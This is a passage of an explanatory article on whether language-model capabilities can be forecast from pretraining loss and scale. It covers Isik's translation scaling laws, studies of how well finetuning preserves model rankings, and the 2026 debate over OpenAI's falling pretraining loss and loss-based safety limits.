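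The first version of the paper, from February 2024, had a broad title about large language models and reported only BLEU and loss for translation. Isik and colleagues later added COMET and the alignment score. The version at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations was called *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*, and a January 2026 version restored the original title.

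### How reliable are the fitted curves?

With three adjustable coefficients, the formula can closely fit almost any four scores that rise smoothly, so the evidence for it comes from the later checkpoints that the researchers left out of the fit.

The coefficients themselves look alarming. For English to German with the even mixture, α is 9 with the smallest finetuning set and 9.91 million with the largest. Much of this comes from the way the formula is written. It can be rearranged as

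f(D) = c · (ln(D/D₀))^β

where c = α^β and D₀ is the amount of pretraining at which the predicted score is zero. In this form, c rises only from about 5 to 21 across the three German finetuning sets, while β falls from 0.75 to 0.19. The curves are more alike than the published numbers suggest, but a developer still can't take the coefficients from one dataset and reuse them for another.

The rearranged formula also doesn't work for very small amounts of pretraining data. With 6 million finetuning tokens, D₀ is about half a billion. The predicted BLEU score is zero at D₀, and the formula has no meaningful value below it. Even a model with no pretraining can learn something from the finetuning data, so the formula can't describe the earliest part of pretraining.

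BLEU cannot exceed 100, but the formula has no upper limit. For most of the fits this hardly matters, because the curve would reach 100 only with an impossible amount of text. But in one of the failed French cases, with English-only pretraining and 42 million finetuning tokens, β is about 11,100 and α is tiny, so the formula behaves almost exactly like D raised to the power 0.285. The predicted score then nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in data, so a score of 15 would pass 100 within three such increases, though the real scores had already stopped following the curve.

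It is also hard to say how accurate the successful predictions were. The paper reports errors as Huber loss, which squares small errors but gives large ones less weight than squaring would, so that a few outliers don't dominate the fit. The largest error for the even mixtures is 0.061. If this was calculated on BLEU itself, a typical prediction was off by about 0.7 points, which is very good. But the researchers fitted the logarithm of BLEU, and on that scale a single prediction with an error of 0.061 would be wrong by a factor of nearly two. The first reading better matches the paper's description of a close fit, but an average error in BLEU points would have made the accuracy clear.

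The reported errors also don't distinguish the successful fits from the failed ones. The two English-to-French fits that broke down have errors of 0.042 and 0.034, both lower than the 0.061 for a fit the authors count as a success. The calculation may have left out the checkpoints after the break. Either way, readers need the plots to see where the formula failed.

Anyone repeating the work would also have to resolve a discrepancy in the training details. The paper reports 300 finetuning steps, each with 128 sequences of 512 tokens. That is about 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the largest German set, so the model could not have used most of the data. The figure of 300 steps is also hard to reconcile with 5 to 7 hours of finetuning, and may be a misprint.

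Finally, the formula predicts only how the same model will perform after more pretraining. The experiments went up to 131 billion tokens, while developers now pretrain on trillions. The researchers fitted separate curves for their two model sizes and offered no way to derive one curve from the other. A developer who wants to use a small model to forecast a large one needs a different kind of law, such as the one in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, in which model size and the amount of data increase together.

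## What do her results imply for forecasting capabilities from pretraining?

Isik's results suggest that a good forecast of a model's loss can still be a poor forecast of what the model will be able to do. To get from a planned training run to the abilities of the finished model, a developer has to make three predictions:

- **Loss from scale.** How low will the loss be after a given amount of pretraining?
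- **Task score from loss.** How well will a model with that loss do on a real task?
- **Performance after finetuning from performance before it.** If one pretrained model beats another, will it still be ahead once both have had further training?

Forecasting capabilities from pretraining involves predicting loss from scale, task performance from loss, and performance after finetuning from performance before it. The first prediction is usually good, but the other two may be less reliable. Isik's 2024 translation paper predicted the score after finetuning directly from the number of pretraining tokens, so it tested all three together. When English-to-French scores departed from the curve, the loss after finetuning kept falling smoothly, so the failure was in predicting the score from the loss. Her follow-up, *The Magic Correlations*, mainly tests the third prediction.

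### Does the better model stay better after finetuning?

Fan and colleagues pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size they trained nine versions, each on a different mixture of web pages, code and reference material such as Wikipedia. The web pages came from one of three collections and made up 65%, 45% or 25% of the text.

They then finetuned all 18 models on the same collection of instructions and answers. Before and after finetuning, they tested each model on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks covering common sense, science, language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) and semantic understanding (such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing).

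For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before finetuning and the nine scores after. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier scores perfectly predicted the differences between mixtures, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were no help in predicting them. A negative correlation would mean that mixtures with higher scores before finetuning tended to have lower scores after it.

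The average was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. (The paper's table gives 0.49 and 0.59, its text 0.51 and 0.60.) On a benchmark with a correlation of 0.6, the early score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the later one. Individual benchmarks differed enormously:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation, 240 million parameters | Correlation, 1 billion parameters |
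|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending for a passage | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| SIQA | Reasoning about social situations | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MNLI | Language inference | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −0.07 | −0.43 |

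A developer could safely use early HellaSwag scores to predict later HellaSwag scores. But the early scores would be a poor guide to common sense in general, because mixtures that raised scores on one common-sense benchmark often lowered them on another.

Each of these correlations is based on only nine mixtures, so it has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Nine of the 20 benchmarks exceed that at each size. For a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. HellaSwag's result is still convincing, but the true correlation for WiC could be zero. The difference between the two averages could also be due to chance. The 20 benchmarks provide limited extra evidence because they were all tested on the same nine mixtures.

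#### A dataset that helped the small model and hurt the large one

Fan and colleagues also compared two of the web collections. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that pass a strict filter for educational content, while RefinedWeb is filtered much more lightly. On language inference before finetuning, the FineWeb-Edu models scored 5.0 percentage points higher than the RefinedWeb models at the small size and 4.4 points lower at the large size. Finetuning narrowed this reversal but didn't remove it. On science, the FineWeb-Edu models scored higher at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

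A developer who had used the small models to choose data for language inference would therefore have chosen the wrong collection for the large ones. The mistake would have come from using task scores at one model size to predict those at another. Finetuning did not cause the reversal, which was already present before it.

It is less clear that the filter caused the reversal. The RefinedWeb mixtures took their code from a collection called StarCoder and the FineWeb-Edu mixtures took theirs from The Stack v2, so the code source changed along with the filter. The small and large models may also have differed in more than size. The main text gives 12 billion pretraining tokens for the small models and 52 billion for the large ones, although the training settings in the appendix imply about 210 billion for both. One of the four language inference benchmarks, CommitmentBank, has only 56 questions,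 so each answer is worth 1.8 points. The authors recommend trying data mixtures at several model sizes before a major run, which is sensible whatever caused the reversal.

The models' confidence, meaning the average probability they gave to the answers they chose, followed a different pattern. The correlation between confidence before and after finetuning averaged 0.66 at the small size and 0.41 at the large size. The authors suggest that larger models develop a separate level of confidence for each kind of task during finetuning, but this is still a guess because it is based on only two sizes and nine mixtures.

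The study used a single finetuning dataset and no reinforcement learning, and it left out code generation, long documents and safety.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of pretrained models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a task score. The paper's last author, Koyejo, is Isik's doctoral adviser.

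Suppose a cookery test asks what makes bread rise, and the options are yeast, flour, salt and oil. The usual way to mark a language model's answer has three steps:

1. Look up the probability the model gives each option, out of everything it might write next. Say yeast gets 10%, flour 5%, salt 3% and oil 2%. The loss on the correct answer is 2.30.
2. Ignore everything that isn't one of the options, and rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Yeast now has 50%.
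3. Mark the question correct if the right option has the largest share, as it does here.

Now suppose a model trained with more computation gives yeast 20%, flour 25%, salt 3% and oil 2%. The loss on yeast has improved to 1.61. But after rescaling, yeast has 40% and flour 50%, so the model gets the question wrong. To predict whether the model will answer correctly, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change as well as that of the right one, but an ordinary scaling law for loss predicts only the loss on the text that actually comes next.

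The researchers measured how much each step reduces predictability. For every question, they calculated the correlation between models' training computation and their scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. After the researchers rescaled that probability to the available options, only about 40% did. Marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

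Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score doesn't recover what was lost in the rescaling, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Some researchers had hoped that a smoother score like this one, which gives partial credit according to the probability on each option, would solve the problem.

These results concern single questions. A benchmark average can be steadier because some of the fluctuations cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Gadre and others in which combined results from dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than individual tasks.

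But even whole tasks often scale irregularly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues found that performance scaled regularly as pretraining loss fell in 18 of 46 tasks (their 39% figure). They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The English-to-French failure is therefore one of many, although the causes may differ.

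### When longer pretraining makes finetuning less effective

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a different kind of failure in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After finetuning on instructions, OLMo-1B, an openly available language model, did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion.

Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change, so finetuning disturbs more of what the model has learned. A developer who stopped at the best pretraining result would then get a worse finished model than one who stopped earlier.

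Too much pretraining probably isn't what went wrong with English to French. Isik's models had at most about 170 pretraining tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the longest OLMo run. Her models pretrained on an even mixture of English and French were trained on as much text as the English-only ones, and their scores kept following the curve. A mismatch between data and task can explain that difference, but the amount of pretraining alone can't. A forecast of performance after finetuning may have to allow for both problems.

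### The case for predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predict benchmark accuracy from the training budget without using the loss as an intermediate step. If the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed, they find that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks:

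−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is the amount of training computation and the fit supplies A and α. As a made-up example, take a model with 50% accuracy and an α of 0.15. Ten times as much computation would raise its accuracy to about 61%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to about 71%.

Predicting downstream scores directly extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method, which first predicts the loss and then converts it into a score. In the two-stage method, an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. The tests used models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, with two data mixtures.

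The fixed ratio of tokens to parameters matters because a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little can use the same amount of computation but perform differently. The researchers also offer a more complicated formula for when the ratio varies.

The success of Krajewski and colleagues conflicts with the sceptical results less than it first appears to. They predicted average accuracy as a developer scales up an otherwise fixed recipe. The reversal in *The Magic Correlations* appeared when the developer also changed the data, and Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations for individual questions. A developer who has settled on a recipe is therefore better placed to forecast than one still choosing between datasets. The direct method covers only pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether their ranking will stay the same after finetuning.

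Patel and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper, look for other proxy metrics that could forecast task performance better than cross-entropy loss does.

### What does OpenAI's faster-falling loss show?

The question now also matters for the largest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using loss to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He argued that most other techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

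Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI reported, is the loss itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, although he finds it fascinating how well it tracks models' perceived real-world performance.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes data on 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, or seven times as fast. The typical (geometric average) probability the models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and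 about 17% a year after it.

Isik doesn't appear to have commented on these figures, so applying her findings to them is an inference from her published work.

#### Does the trend predict future loss?

METR's graph plots loss against each model's release date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to data, model size or computation. The graph therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same plot against training computation.

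The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks much of the acceleration comes from OpenAI catching up after struggling to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's view, OpenAI then benefited all at once from two years of research and a backlog of available computing power. If so, the loss could fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up.

The measurement is also open to question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little unseen text to test on.

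#### Does a lower loss predict greater ability?

Models have sometimes become more capable with little change in loss. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

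Progress on benchmarks sped up during that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, and that the change came in April 2024. The index covers models from many developers, so it doesn't directly measure OpenAI's progress, but it shows that benchmark scores can rise quickly while one leading company's loss stays nearly flat.

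The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor another index, called MCI, broke from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR's note on this had less review than its usual research.

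Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, also estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. He studied 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Together these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving.

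Loss can therefore be useful for forecasting even if it leaves out about half of the improvement. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. He also gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could otherwise be very capable, to show how the measure could mislead.

OpenAI measured its loss only on code, and Isik's French results suggest caution in using progress on one kind of text to predict performance on a poorly matched task. For the open models, though, Ivanov found that measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference. Loss on code may therefore be an adequate guide to overall progress, but an index that combines many benchmarks can hide a task that is getting worse.

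#### What happens after pretraining?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He had earlier worked with Gordon and Duh on the rule that BLEU rises exponentially as loss falls. Kaplan now writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

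*The Magic Correlations* found a moderate link between performance before and after supervised finetuning in models with at most 1 billion parameters. We can't assume the same link holds for a frontier model after extensive reinforcement learning, so the result helps only a little in forecasting that model's capabilities.

The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is good evidence that its pretrained models are improving faster than before at predicting its code. That probably gives later training a stronger starting point, especially for programming. It doesn't show which new abilities will appear, or at what loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's graph.

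This also affects the proposal to use loss as a safety limit. As Kaplan describes it, developers would agree on shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate held for frontier models, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining.
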